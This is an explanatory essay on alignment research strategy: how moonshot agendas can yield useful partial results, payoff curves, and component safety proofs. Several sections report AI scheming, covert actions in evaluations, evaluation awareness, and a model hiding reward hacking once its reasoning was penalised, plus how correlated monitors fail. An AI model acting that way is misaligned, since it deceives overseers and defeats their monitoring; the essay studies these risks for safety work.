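# Designing alignment moonshots so that partial success is useful

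## What is an alignment moonshot, and what counts as partial success?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. An alignment moonshot is a research agenda that seeks a full solution to a core part of this problem but is unlikely to find one. Since most moonshots will fall short, much of their value depends on what people can do with their partial results.

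### Alignment and scheming

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model produces answers or takes actions, a grader scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But a grader can reward only what looks good to it, so a model that skips the hard part of a task and reports success may score as well as one that did the work. *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, traces its reasons for expecting worse misalignment in future models to this limitation.

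In the first essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes alignment as a conflict between two goals. One is safety, by which he means avoiding a loss of control, where AI systems seek power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. The other is access to the benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task. People could avoid the danger by never building such systems, but they would give up the cures and technologies that the systems might bring.

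Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" and worried mainly about future ones. Reports from 2026 are less reassuring. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British safety evaluation in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, took unauthorised actions online. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, for the UK AI Security Institute, that developers still cannot guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended.

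Scheming is the kind of misalignment that makes progress hardest to measure. A scheming model behaves well when observed so that it can pursue other goals later. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then hides the evidence. To an observer, the trader looks as lawful as an honest colleague, and more successful. Apollo Research explains that training could produce such a model because overseers penalise only the misbehaviour they catch, so training reinforces misbehaviour that raises the score and escapes their notice. In September 2025 OpenAI still regarded seriously harmful scheming as a future risk and saw no evidence that deployed models could suddenly begin it. A year later Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, wrote in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that such concerns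 were no longer only a matter for thought experiments.

### Why anyone funds a moonshot

The word "moonshot" comes from the American Moon programme, which President John F. Kennedy defended in the 1962 speech that opens the Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots*. The comparison makes alignment research sound better understood than it is, because engineers in 1962 knew the physics of reaching the Moon, while researchers who seek a full solution to alignment often don't know whether one exists.

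They also disagree about what a full solution would be. An agenda's full ambition is the final result its authors say they are aiming for. Carlsmith would call alignment solved once people had built superintelligent agents and could safely use their main abilities, without having lost control. Stricter standards, which Carlsmith deliberately sets aside, would require methods that work even for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or permanent security against loss of control. So the same outcome could be a full success for one agenda and a partial success for another.

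Funders know that the odds are poor. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a guide to the large American funder's 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals, lists "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" last among its 21 research areas. The funder warns that the topic is promising in the abstract but has failed to make clear progress, so proposals face a high bar. Applicants must explain how their agenda would deal with threats such as scheming "if all the research bets pay off", and argue that its central problems are tractable. None of the criteria for this area concerns what the agenda would yield if only some of the bets paid off.

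The usual justification for funding such work is hits-based reasoning, the idea that a few very large successes can make up for many failures. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results gives both grants an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so the funder regards them as equally promising. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it said it was open to work with more than a 90% chance of failure. Coefficient Giving can point to historical hits, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's investment in agricultural research that sparked the Green Revolution, and to disappointments of its own, such as gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved lives.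 It also concedes that its estimates are probably too optimistic, which is a reason to favour safer projects.

Suppose the risky grant still prevents 200 deaths when it misses its goal. Its expected value rises to 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 200 = 680 deaths prevented, and more than a quarter of that total comes from the cases where it misses. Coefficient Giving therefore looks for projects "where even partial success could be highly valuable".

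### Three ways to fall short

A partial success achieves part of a moonshot's goal. It may cover fewer components, work in a narrower setting or give a weaker guarantee.

Besides the model, an AI product has many components, such as filters that screen the model's outputs, software that carries out its commands, and controls on the files it may open. A team might set out to prove the whole product safe and finish with a proof for the file controls alone. The model may still give bad advice, but as long as the proof's assumptions hold, it cannot open files that the controls block, such as payroll records.

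A partial success may work only in a narrower setting. For example, a detector of false reports might work when a model writes software, where people can check the report by running the code, but fail when the model gives business advice. Researchers often narrow the setting on purpose. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes research on "model organisms", in which researchers build toy environments that bring out misalignment in real models, so that they can measure whether a remedy works. Carlsmith uses "handling" the alignment problem to cover a much more ambitious case, in which people have built superintelligent agents and kept control, but can use them safely only for a limited set of tasks, such as mathematical research, or under extremely tight restrictions.

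A weaker guarantee replaces "never" with "rarely", or "in every case" with "in every case we tried". OpenAI and Apollo Research produced a result of this kind when they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these evaluations independently of the training tasks. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The rules forbid covert action outright, so even 0.4% falls short of the aim, and some of the remaining failures were serious.

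Most results fall short in more than one respect, and researchers can sometimes reduce one shortfall by accepting another, for instance by narrowing the setting until a strong guarantee becomes possible. Saying that a project achieved half of its agenda is therefore nearly meaningless. It could mean a perfect guarantee for half the components or a guarantee for all of them that holds half the time, and the remaining danger is different in each case.

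### Standalone value

A partial success may still have no benefit. A result's standalone value is the safety benefit it brings even if nothing else in the agenda succeeds. A result must pass three tests to have standalone value.

Someone outside the project, such as an auditor, a regulator or a company's monitoring team, must be able to use the result without the original researchers' help. A documented tool would meet this requirement, unlike a skill that only its inventors have.

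The result must also be useful if the rest of the project is never completed. A lemma, which is a minor theorem proved as a step towards a larger one, may be correct and outsiders may understand it, but it does not make anyone safer if its only use is in a safety proof that nobody finishes.

Finally, users must know the limits of the result. This matters more in alignment than in most engineering because the system itself may work against its safeguards. *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment* describes several possible worlds, an approach borrowed from cryptography. In one of them, "Adversaria", capable AI systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. Partial solutions are dangerous there because they create a false sense of security. Nobody has shown that we live in Adversaria, but in case we do, developers who know exactly where a safeguard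 stops working can reduce the risk by adding other protection there or keeping the system out of situations the safeguard doesn't cover.

The anti-scheming training, though not a moonshot, shows that a result can meet some tests for partial success and not others. Another developer could write similar rules and train on them, and fewer covert actions would be welcome whatever happened to the rest of alignment research. But the training's limits are hard to establish. OpenAI acknowledges that such training may remove scheming or may teach a model to conceal it better, and both outcomes look the same from outside. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being evaluated, and when the researchers removed this awareness from the models' written reasoning, covert actions increased. On a separate set of conversations representative of ordinary use, the training cut deception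 only from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI measured this differently and cautions against comparing the two results directly. A prospective user therefore knows much less about how often the models would misbehave at work than about how often they did in the evaluations.

A result's limits can also change. OpenAI's findings depend on researchers being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A result that depends on such a property needs rechecking with each new generation of models.

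Projects also produce useful things that nobody planned as results, such as trained staff, reusable software and better questions. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* defends this sort of research with the example of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed. The essay disagrees with ARC's statement of the problem and with every proposed solution, but values the discussion that came from people trying to solve it or to explain why they could not. These gains are real, but they don't help much in choosing between agendas, because almost any competent project trains its staff, and the same people might have learned as much elsewhere. By contrast, researchers can describe a designed partial result and its intended user before they begin, so a funder can later check whether they produced it.

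### Graceful degradation

An agenda degrades gracefully if its benefit shrinks gradually, instead of disappearing at once, as it falls further short of its goal. The term "graceful degradation" comes from engineering. SEBoK's *Tolerance (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a systems engineering reference work, contrasts a system that degrades gracefully as stress increases with one that collapses quickly when the pressure exceeds its capacity to adapt. For example, when a connection slows, an online video service can lower the resolution so that the viewer can still follow the film, while a service that could send only the sharpest picture would freeze. For a research agenda, the stress is a failed idea, a lost grant or a deadline that arrives too soon.

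Some projects are worthless until complete. *Make Mega Projects More Modular* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) gives the example of a nuclear reactor, which is of no use even when 95% complete, and contrasts such monolithic, custom-built projects with modular ones. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) describes a modular case, a school-building programme in Nepal. The planners used simple designs that builders could repeat quickly, finished a number of districts within a year, and continued district by district until they had covered the country. If the money had run out halfway, children in the finished districts would still have had their schools.

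The analogy is weak because a Nepalese school still works when the next valley lacks one, whereas a scheming model might look for the single component that nobody has secured. Dividing an alignment agenda into modules is therefore not enough to make partial success useful, because each module must also reduce risk on its own.

### Five agendas

The table applies these ideas to five agendas. It uses two terms from the work on proofs. A specification states precisely which behaviour is acceptable, and a world model describes mathematically the environment in which a system acts. ARC's estimation theory concerns failures too rare to show up in random tests. Open Philanthropy also invited proposals on that problem, preferring settings in which brute-force sampling can check the estimates. Brain emulation, which means running a faithful model of a brain on a computer, is included because Carlsmith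 counts high-fidelity emulations of human brains among the possible ways to gain the main benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent AI agents.

| Agenda | Full ambition | A possible partial result | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component proofs | A proof that an AI system's actions will meet a safety specification, given a world model | A proof for one piece of software, such as the controls on an agent's access to files | Engineers who build and secure the systems around AI models |
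| Latent-knowledge methods | A way to make any model report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer | A detector of false reports that works on one kind of task | Teams that monitor models in use |
| Network explanations | A complete account of the computations behind a network's behaviour | An account of the computations behind one risky behaviour | Auditors who examine a model before release |
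| ARC's estimation theory | Estimates, deduced from a network's structure, that reveal catastrophic behaviour too rare for testing to find | A better estimate of how often a small network gives one rare output on a defined range of inputs | Evaluators who cannot run enough tests to see a failure |
| Brain emulation | A working emulation of a whole human brain that can do intellectual work in place of AI agents | A validated model of one brain circuit or region | Neuroscientists, and AI researchers who want to compare or borrow its mechanisms |

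## How much does partial progress reduce the risk?

An agenda's payoff curve describes how much risk researchers remove as they achieve more of the agenda. Its shape depends on the threat as well as the research. For example, proven file controls eliminate one kind of accident, but a scheming agent may have other ways to do damage.

### Four payoff curves

On a steady curve, each piece of progress removes about as much risk as the one before. Suppose a thousand companies run AI agents that sometimes delete files by mistake, and a proven file control prevents these accidents at any company that installs it. Once two hundred companies have installed it, about a fifth of the accidents stop, even if the rest haven't. Everyday accidents often follow such a curve because one company's accidents don't depend on another company's safeguards.

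On a threshold curve, progress barely reduces the risk until it passes a certain point. A risk that recurs many times can produce this shape. Suppose a scheming model will attempt sabotage 100 times, a single missed attempt means catastrophe, and a detector has the same independent chance of catching each attempt. If it catches 90% of attempts, its chance of catching all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. At 99% per attempt the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Most of the research may go into reaching the first 90%, which would leave the risk almost unchanged.

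That calculation assumes, rather oddly, that people keep running the model after they catch it. If they shut it down for good at the first detection, only the first attempt matters, and the 90% detector prevents the catastrophe nine times out of ten. How people plan to respond to a warning can therefore change the payoff curve as much as a better detector would.

A conjunctive curve arises when researchers must solve every sub-problem to get the benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses computer security as an example in MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Adding a password check doesn't make an insecure operating system secure, because an attacker can use any exposed part of the system, or anything that part interacts with, so engineers have to build all of it robustly.

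If an agenda has four necessary sub-problems with independent outcomes, its chance of success is the product of their four chances. If each is 50%, the total is 6.25%. Raising one of them to 90% raises the total to 11.25%, a gain of five percentage points. If the other three are at only 10% each, the same improvement raises the total from 0.05% to 0.09%, a gain 125 times smaller. Equally good work on one sub-problem can therefore differ greatly in value, depending on three others that the team may never have worked on.

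Narrowing the goal can help more than solving a sub-problem. MIRI gives the example of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. It does less than a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because its developers couldn't review as much code as Ubuntu has with the care they require. In the four-part example, a narrower setting in which two of the sub-problems don't arise would raise the chance of success from 6.25% to 25% before any sub-problem was solved, though success would bring a smaller benefit.

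Developers hope for a fourth kind of curve, redundant layers, in which any one of several safeguards may be enough to stop a dangerous action. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists several layers for one of the company's models, including its training, safeguards that act while it runs, and monitoring after launch. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 30% of dangerous actions, independently of one another. All three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Adding a fourth independent safeguard that misses half of all dangerous actions cuts this to 1.35%, so even a mediocre partial result reduces the risk as soon as it is put to use.

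A fourth safeguard adds nothing if whatever defeats the other three defeats it too. Three filters that rely on the same language model may miss the same cases, and a scheming model has a reason to search for actions that every safeguard misses. Anyone assessing a new safeguard should therefore test it on the cases that the existing ones miss, because its average performance is a poor guide to how much it will add.

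Correlation has the opposite effect on a conjunctive curve. If a single insight would solve all four sub-problems, so that they succeed or fail together, the overall chance is 50% instead of 6.25%. Improving one of them separately then doesn't raise the overall chance, because the other three still fail together half the time.

### Measuring progress in odds

Yudkowsky's dialogue concerns a fictional start-up whose drones will buy and sell goods. An investor hopes that expert advice will raise the company's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. The security expert replies that effort on a hard project multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. Good advice might improve the odds fivefold, from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against, but the chance of success would still round to 0%. For a project with a 15% chance, the expert says, it would make sense to look for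 ways to reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise that project's chance to about 47%.

This reasoning relies on a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steep in between. In 2022 Yudkowsky, by then deeply pessimistic about AI, proposed measuring progress by humanity's log-odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one bit, whatever the starting odds.

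Doublings of the odds of survival are a good measure of partial work. One doubling from 1,000,000:1 against barely changes the percentage chance, but twenty bring the odds to about even. People who disagree about how likely we are to survive may still agree that a particular result would double the odds.

Measuring progress in expected bits can mislead, however, when people are unsure how likely survival is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the odds are 1,000,000:1 against survival and a 10% chance that survival already stands at 15%. Project A would add three bits (three doublings of the odds of survival), but only in the first case. Project B would add one bit, but only in the second. A adds more expected bits, 2.7 to B's 0.1. But A raises the overall probability of survival by about 0.0006 percentage points, while B raises it by 1.1, well over a thousand times as much. If the aim is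 to survive, people should concentrate on the possibilities in which survival is neither hopeless nor assured. Yudkowsky is wary of such reasoning, because people who plan around convenient assumptions tend to stop paying attention to their actual situation.

Informed people's estimates of the risk differ widely. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Doubling the odds of survival would remove about 16 percentage points of risk at the middle of the old range, but only about three at the middle of the new one. Transformer disagrees with the optimists and considers some of the biggest problems far from solved.

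### Does partial work miss the central difficulty?

All this arithmetic assumes that a partial result helps with the real problem. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) and concluded that most of them do not help.

Soares is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost every kind of intellectual work. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities fairly suddenly begin to work far outside the situations it trained on, but its good behaviour does not carry over. Evolution is a precedent, because natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and their descendants eventually became clever enough to invent birth control. In an earlier essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that aiming an AGI at anything at all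 is harder than choosing a good target.

Soares argues that such a turn would undermine partial results in work on latent knowledge. Suppose researchers train a second system, a reporter, to reveal what a model knows, and it works on every model so far. After the turn, the model may be gaining abilities from something other than training, much as people get most of their technical knowledge from culture rather than genes. Developers might then be unable to train away the problems that the reporter finds. The model may also start to use concepts that the reporter can't decode. Soares compares this to a team that scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learns to read vision and hunger, but finds its tools badly lacking once one species takes up abstract mathematics. The reporter would stop working when people needed it most, rather than degrade gracefully.

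Researchers might not see this problem coming. Soares does not expect much more advance evidence of it than we already have, so good results on today's models are compatible with both his view and a more hopeful one. That makes his argument hard to refute, and some researchers find it too vague to be worth engaging with. Good results today also aren't enough to show that a partial success is relevant to the problem.

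Soares proposes more attempts at the central problem. He calls it "normally hard" and thinks very little effort goes into solving it. He doubts even the individual agendas he likes best, but he would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing about a hundred fairly uncorrelated ones. For example, a hundred independent agendas with a 1% chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, the hundred are worth little more than one. So a field can rationally fund agendas that would be worthless if they failed, as long as they would fail for different reasons.

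Even so, Soares thinks some partial results are useful. He endorses work on understanding neural networks, and says better tools for it would help even if they fell well short of what he thinks a solution needs. He expects them to serve as a "force-multiplier" for some other plan, which nobody has found yet.

Three months before Soares's essay appeared, Adam Shimi of the research company Conjecture answered a similar complaint in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. Shimi wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal either, but he argues that science rarely advances through one clearly adequate idea. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than the Earth-centred system it eventually replaced. The mathematician Yutaka Taniyama had, according to his friend Goro Shimura, a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction", and the two men's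 conjecture later led to a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Shimi therefore wants many researchers approaching alignment from different angles, because each angle reveals evidence that the others miss but eventually stops producing more.

The historical record is weaker support than it looks, because historians remember the odd ideas that worked. One commenter on Shimi's essay guessed that many bad ideas had also looked bad from the start. The commenter added that in many of these stories a strange idea solved *some* important problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve a particular one. Another reader noted that some problems have no solution, such as finding a general formula for fifth-degree equations. Shimi also concedes that science has usually taken far longer than the 5 to 15 years he thought in 2022 might remain.

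A more specific reply is that limited methods become parts of better ones. Many proposed schemes for aligning very capable AI need some way of looking inside a model, so a tool that can't solve the problem alone may still be needed for the full solution. In the conjunctive example, this amounts to solving one of the four sub-problems early. The eventual solution may make the tool obsolete, as deep learning did to much of the earlier research on computer vision, so the argument is strongest for a tool that several schemes would need and that would take years to build. Limited methods might also be enough to align moderately capable systems that could then help with the remaining research.

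The disagreement matters much more for some partial results than for others. A reporter trained on a model's present concepts is vulnerable to every problem Soares describes. A proof about file controls doesn't depend on how the model thinks, so it would still be valid after a sudden jump in ability if its assumptions held, although a more capable model might find more ways around the controls. People should therefore ask which properties of today's models a partial result relies on before counting on it. Whether they should do less incremental research is a wider dispute that depends on what other work that research displaces.

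### When partial success makes things worse

A payoff curve can also fall below zero, meaning that people would have been safer without the result. The most familiar cause is false assurance. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for ten jobs, each with a 10% chance of a serious accident, so it can expect one accident. A new safeguard halves the risk per job, as its makers promised. Reassured, the company uses the agent for thirty jobs instead, and the expected number of accidents rises to 1.5.

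A research field can make the same mistake about its own progress. Soares's essay includes an exchange about researcher Stuart Armstrong's plan to start by selling a form of alignment for limited AI systems and gradually upgrade it. His team's first benchmark used images in which a facial expression and a written word usually matched. When they conflicted, as with a smiling face that had "SAD" written on it, the system was supposed to notice the ambiguity and ask a person which feature counted. Customers might well pay for that, so the plan offered useful results early. Rob Bensinger, who edited the essay, objected that making an image classifier cautious has little in common with making an AGI safe, and that calling both "alignment" could create "a false sense of progress on the original problem". Armstrong replied that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now and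 that practical experiments would produce the next insights. Both could be right, since a cautious classifier can be a good product even if we learn little about AGI from it.

Developers can guard against false assurance by deciding in advance which uses a result would justify, and by tracking the total expected harm across all uses as well as the rate per use. Researchers can help by describing narrowly what they solved, for example by saying that a model "asks for help with ambiguous images" instead of calling it "aligned", which implies much more.

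Progress can also remove a warning sign without fixing the fault. Monitors read models' written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that doesn't accomplish the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

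*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The 61% is a fall in hacking-related vocabulary. Over the same period, features suggesting hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If the number of shortcuts grew in the same proportion, the silent ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, talk of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, an engineer who counted only hacking-related words would have reported a large improvement while the model was getting worse.

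The incident also shows how safeguards come to fail together. Suppose three monitors all read the written reasoning, and each misses 30% of the shortcuts the model mentions and all of those it doesn't. Together they would have missed about 14% of all shortcuts at the start of Google's run and about 38% by the end. Adding a fourth monitor of the same type that missed half of the mentioned shortcuts would have lowered the final figure only to 37%. If the fourth monitor had instead inspected only the finished work and independently missed half of all shortcuts, the figure would have fallen to 19%.

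Dragan and Popa explain that Google uses the incident to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can also keep some checks on the finished work out of training, so that a model never learns to satisfy them, and stop a run if the silent share rises. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is reassuring to the extent that the testers looked for cheating in the work itself and did not rely on the models to mention it.

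Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues that bringing AI closer to human values could make the future worse. An AI system with goals unrelated to human ones might kill everyone and fill the world with something lifeless, such as paperclips. A system with almost human goals would probably care about minds, because people do, and might create enormous numbers of them. If its values were wrong in some small but crucial respect, those minds could suffer on a vast scale. Tomasik concludes that such a near miss could be worse than complete failure.

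Whether partial progress would reduce the risk depends on how likely near misses are and how bad they would be. The figures below are invented, and they set the value of complete failure at zero only as a reference point. They describe research that doubles the chance of success but triples the chance of a near miss.

| Outcome | Value | Chance before the research | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
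| Success | +100 | 10% | 20% |
| Complete failure | 0 | 89% | 77% |
| Near miss | −1,000 | 1% | 3% |

The expected value falls from 0 to −10, so the research does harm. If a near miss had a value of −200 instead, the expected value would rise from 8 to 14. The research breaks even when a near miss has a value of −500, which makes it five times as bad as success is good. Nobody has good estimates for any of these numbers, and people who give special weight to preventing suffering will assign a near miss a far lower value than others do. Tomasik's argument therefore shows that the curve could dip just before the goal, but not that it does.

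Most partial results don't carry this danger, because a file control or a detector of false reports doesn't give an AI system any values. Partial progress on brain-inspired AI may be harmful in a different way, if people learn enough about the brain to build a capable system before they know how to make it safe. Near misses become a threat when people give lasting power to a system whose values are nearly right. People can guard against this by keeping the power to correct the system or shut it down, and by checking for errors that would reverse a goal, such as a minus sign where there should be a plus.

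## What does a safety proof for one component guarantee?

A test can show that file controls refused every forbidden request somebody tried, while a proof can cover every request an agent could make, which matters if the agent may be searching for a gap. But a proof covers only the property that engineers wrote down, under the conditions they assumed. A proved component therefore makes people safer only from dangers that the property rules out and that arise under those conditions.

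### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe the full ambition of the proof-based agendas, which is to give critical AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee as strict as the standards for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing alone can't provide this guarantee. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

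The guarantee depends on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a numerical bound that outsiders can audit. For an AI system that designs DNA sequences, the world model would relate sequences to diseases, and the specification would set the highest acceptable risk. A laboratory would make a sequence only after the verifier had shown that its risk was within that limit.

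The verifier can do this without anyone understanding the neural network that proposed the sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a good world model to be simpler than a good decision-maker, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for winning. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people can rely on an enormous proof they will never read, even one written by an AI system they distrust.

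Each ingredient is graded on its own scale, according to how much safety an approach would provide if it worked, so the same number means different things for different ingredients.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
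| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people made | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules in which neural networks interpret some of the terms | Fuzzing that looks only at the system's responses |
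| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI wrote in parts and people audited | Fuzzing that also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | A complete account of everything people might want | The same search, starting where failures are likeliest |
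| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail. It ranks fairly low on the verifier scale because it can find bugs but can't show that none are left. Dalrymple and colleagues require at least level 8 for a strong guarantee.

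The lower levels are still useful. Standardised tests let a regulator compare two products, and engineers can fix the bugs that fuzzing finds. Developers can also mix levels within a product, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and its users more loosely. Since nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend an "anytime" portfolio, in which researchers work on easier and more ambitious methods at the same time so that something is ready at every stage.

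The scales divide an all-or-nothing goal into steps, but progress on only one scale may achieve little. For example, a verifier at level 10 might prove that a system obeys a rule written in ordinary language, while an opaque AI system decides what the rule means. Even if the proof is perfect, the verified system will repeat every mistake the opaque one makes in interpreting the rule.

Component proofs combine a high level of verification with a modest specification, usually level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that they consider feasible soon, including proofs that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials and that AI chips stop working outside a permitted area. They expect these proofs to be useful even if the most ambitious proposals fail.

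### How component proofs combine

A proof for a whole AI product would usually be too large to do in one piece. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated a method for dividing the work, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers prove that each component behaves as specified as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions, then show that the other components meet those conditions.

Suppose an agent can open a file only by presenting a digital pass. A gate checks the passes, and a pass office issues them according to a permission list. Engineers want to show that the agent can never open the payroll records, so they prove three statements:

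1. The gate opens the payroll records only for a valid payroll pass.
2. The office never issues the agent a payroll pass, as long as the permission list forbids it.
3. The agent cannot forge a pass or obtain one from anywhere except the office.

The agent therefore can't open the payroll records as long as the permission list forbids it. The gate's safety no longer depends on an unproved assumption about the office, but it does depend on the list, which somebody has to protect.

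Now suppose the agent also has a maintenance tool that can edit the list. All three proofs are still correct, but the agent can give itself permission and read everyone's salary. A wrong assumption can make a proof irrelevant rather than just slightly weaker, and no one can tell from the proof alone that this has happened.

The engineers might respond by storing the list in a file that the gate protects. Their reasoning would then be circular, because the gate depends on the office to issue the right passes and the office depends on the gate to protect the list. It could be true that each is safe if the other is, even in a system where both have failed.

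The argument can still work if it proceeds one time step at a time. If the list is correct when the system starts, the office issues only proper passes at the first step. The gate therefore protects the list during that step, so the list is still correct at the second step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build this order into their rule. A component in state *s* shows the output *v*(*s*) to other components. When it receives an input *i*, it moves to a new state *u*(*s*, *i*). Let φ mean that a state is safe, α that an input is acceptable, and γ that an output is as promised. Engineers must prove two implications:

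- φ(*s*) and α(*i*) ⇒ φ(*u*(*s*, *i*)): from a safe state, an acceptable input leads to another safe state.
- φ(*s*) ⇒ γ(*v*(*s*)): in a safe state, the component's output is as promised.

Each component's output depends only on its current state, and its input affects only its next state. Two components can therefore rely on each other without circular reasoning, provided that both start in a safe state. If someone tampered with the permission list before the system first ran, that condition isn't met and the argument doesn't apply.

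When engineers connect components, they must also check that the components' guarantees, together with whatever the outside world supplies, imply every component's assumptions. Capucci and Myers prove that the combined system then has a guarantee of the same form, so engineers can use it as a component of a larger system. Their mathematics extends to some systems that involve chance or obey differential equations. Their work, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, covers the algebra, and they leave practical tools for later.

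A safety proof for one component is useful wherever its assumptions already hold. A later proof can remove one of those assumptions, so early results may become more valuable as the research continues.

### When the world model is wrong

Some assumptions concern the outside world, and no further proof about software can remove them. Suppose a proof shows that a controller fails with probability at most one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. In the worst case, the controller always fails when the model is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most

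0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099,

or about 1%. If mathematicians strengthen the proof a thousandfold, to one failure in a billion, the bound falls by only about 0.0001 percentage points. Halving the chance of a wrong model would cut it to about 0.5%. The 1% is itself somebody's judgement, and people may be overconfident about their own models.

A backup can lower the bound more than a better proof can. If it prevented failure in nine out of ten cases where the model was wrong, the bound would fall to about 0.1%. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching a running system for signs that its world model is inaccurate and handing control to a trustworthy backup when they appear. The backup has to suit the job. A self-driving car, for example, can't simply switch off its controller in traffic.

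Model errors also accumulate. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe for *n* steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. One response is to approve an AI system for a short period and then verify it again, though this helps only if the new check can reveal that the model has become inaccurate.

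Many component proofs avoid most of this problem because they require modeling very little of the world. A proof about the pass gate requires a description of the computer the gate runs on, but no theory of what people do with salary data.

### Attacking a proved system

The best practical evidence comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter, and then had a red team of professional attackers try to break into it. The red team had the source code and all the design documents, but could attack only remotely. The researchers also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

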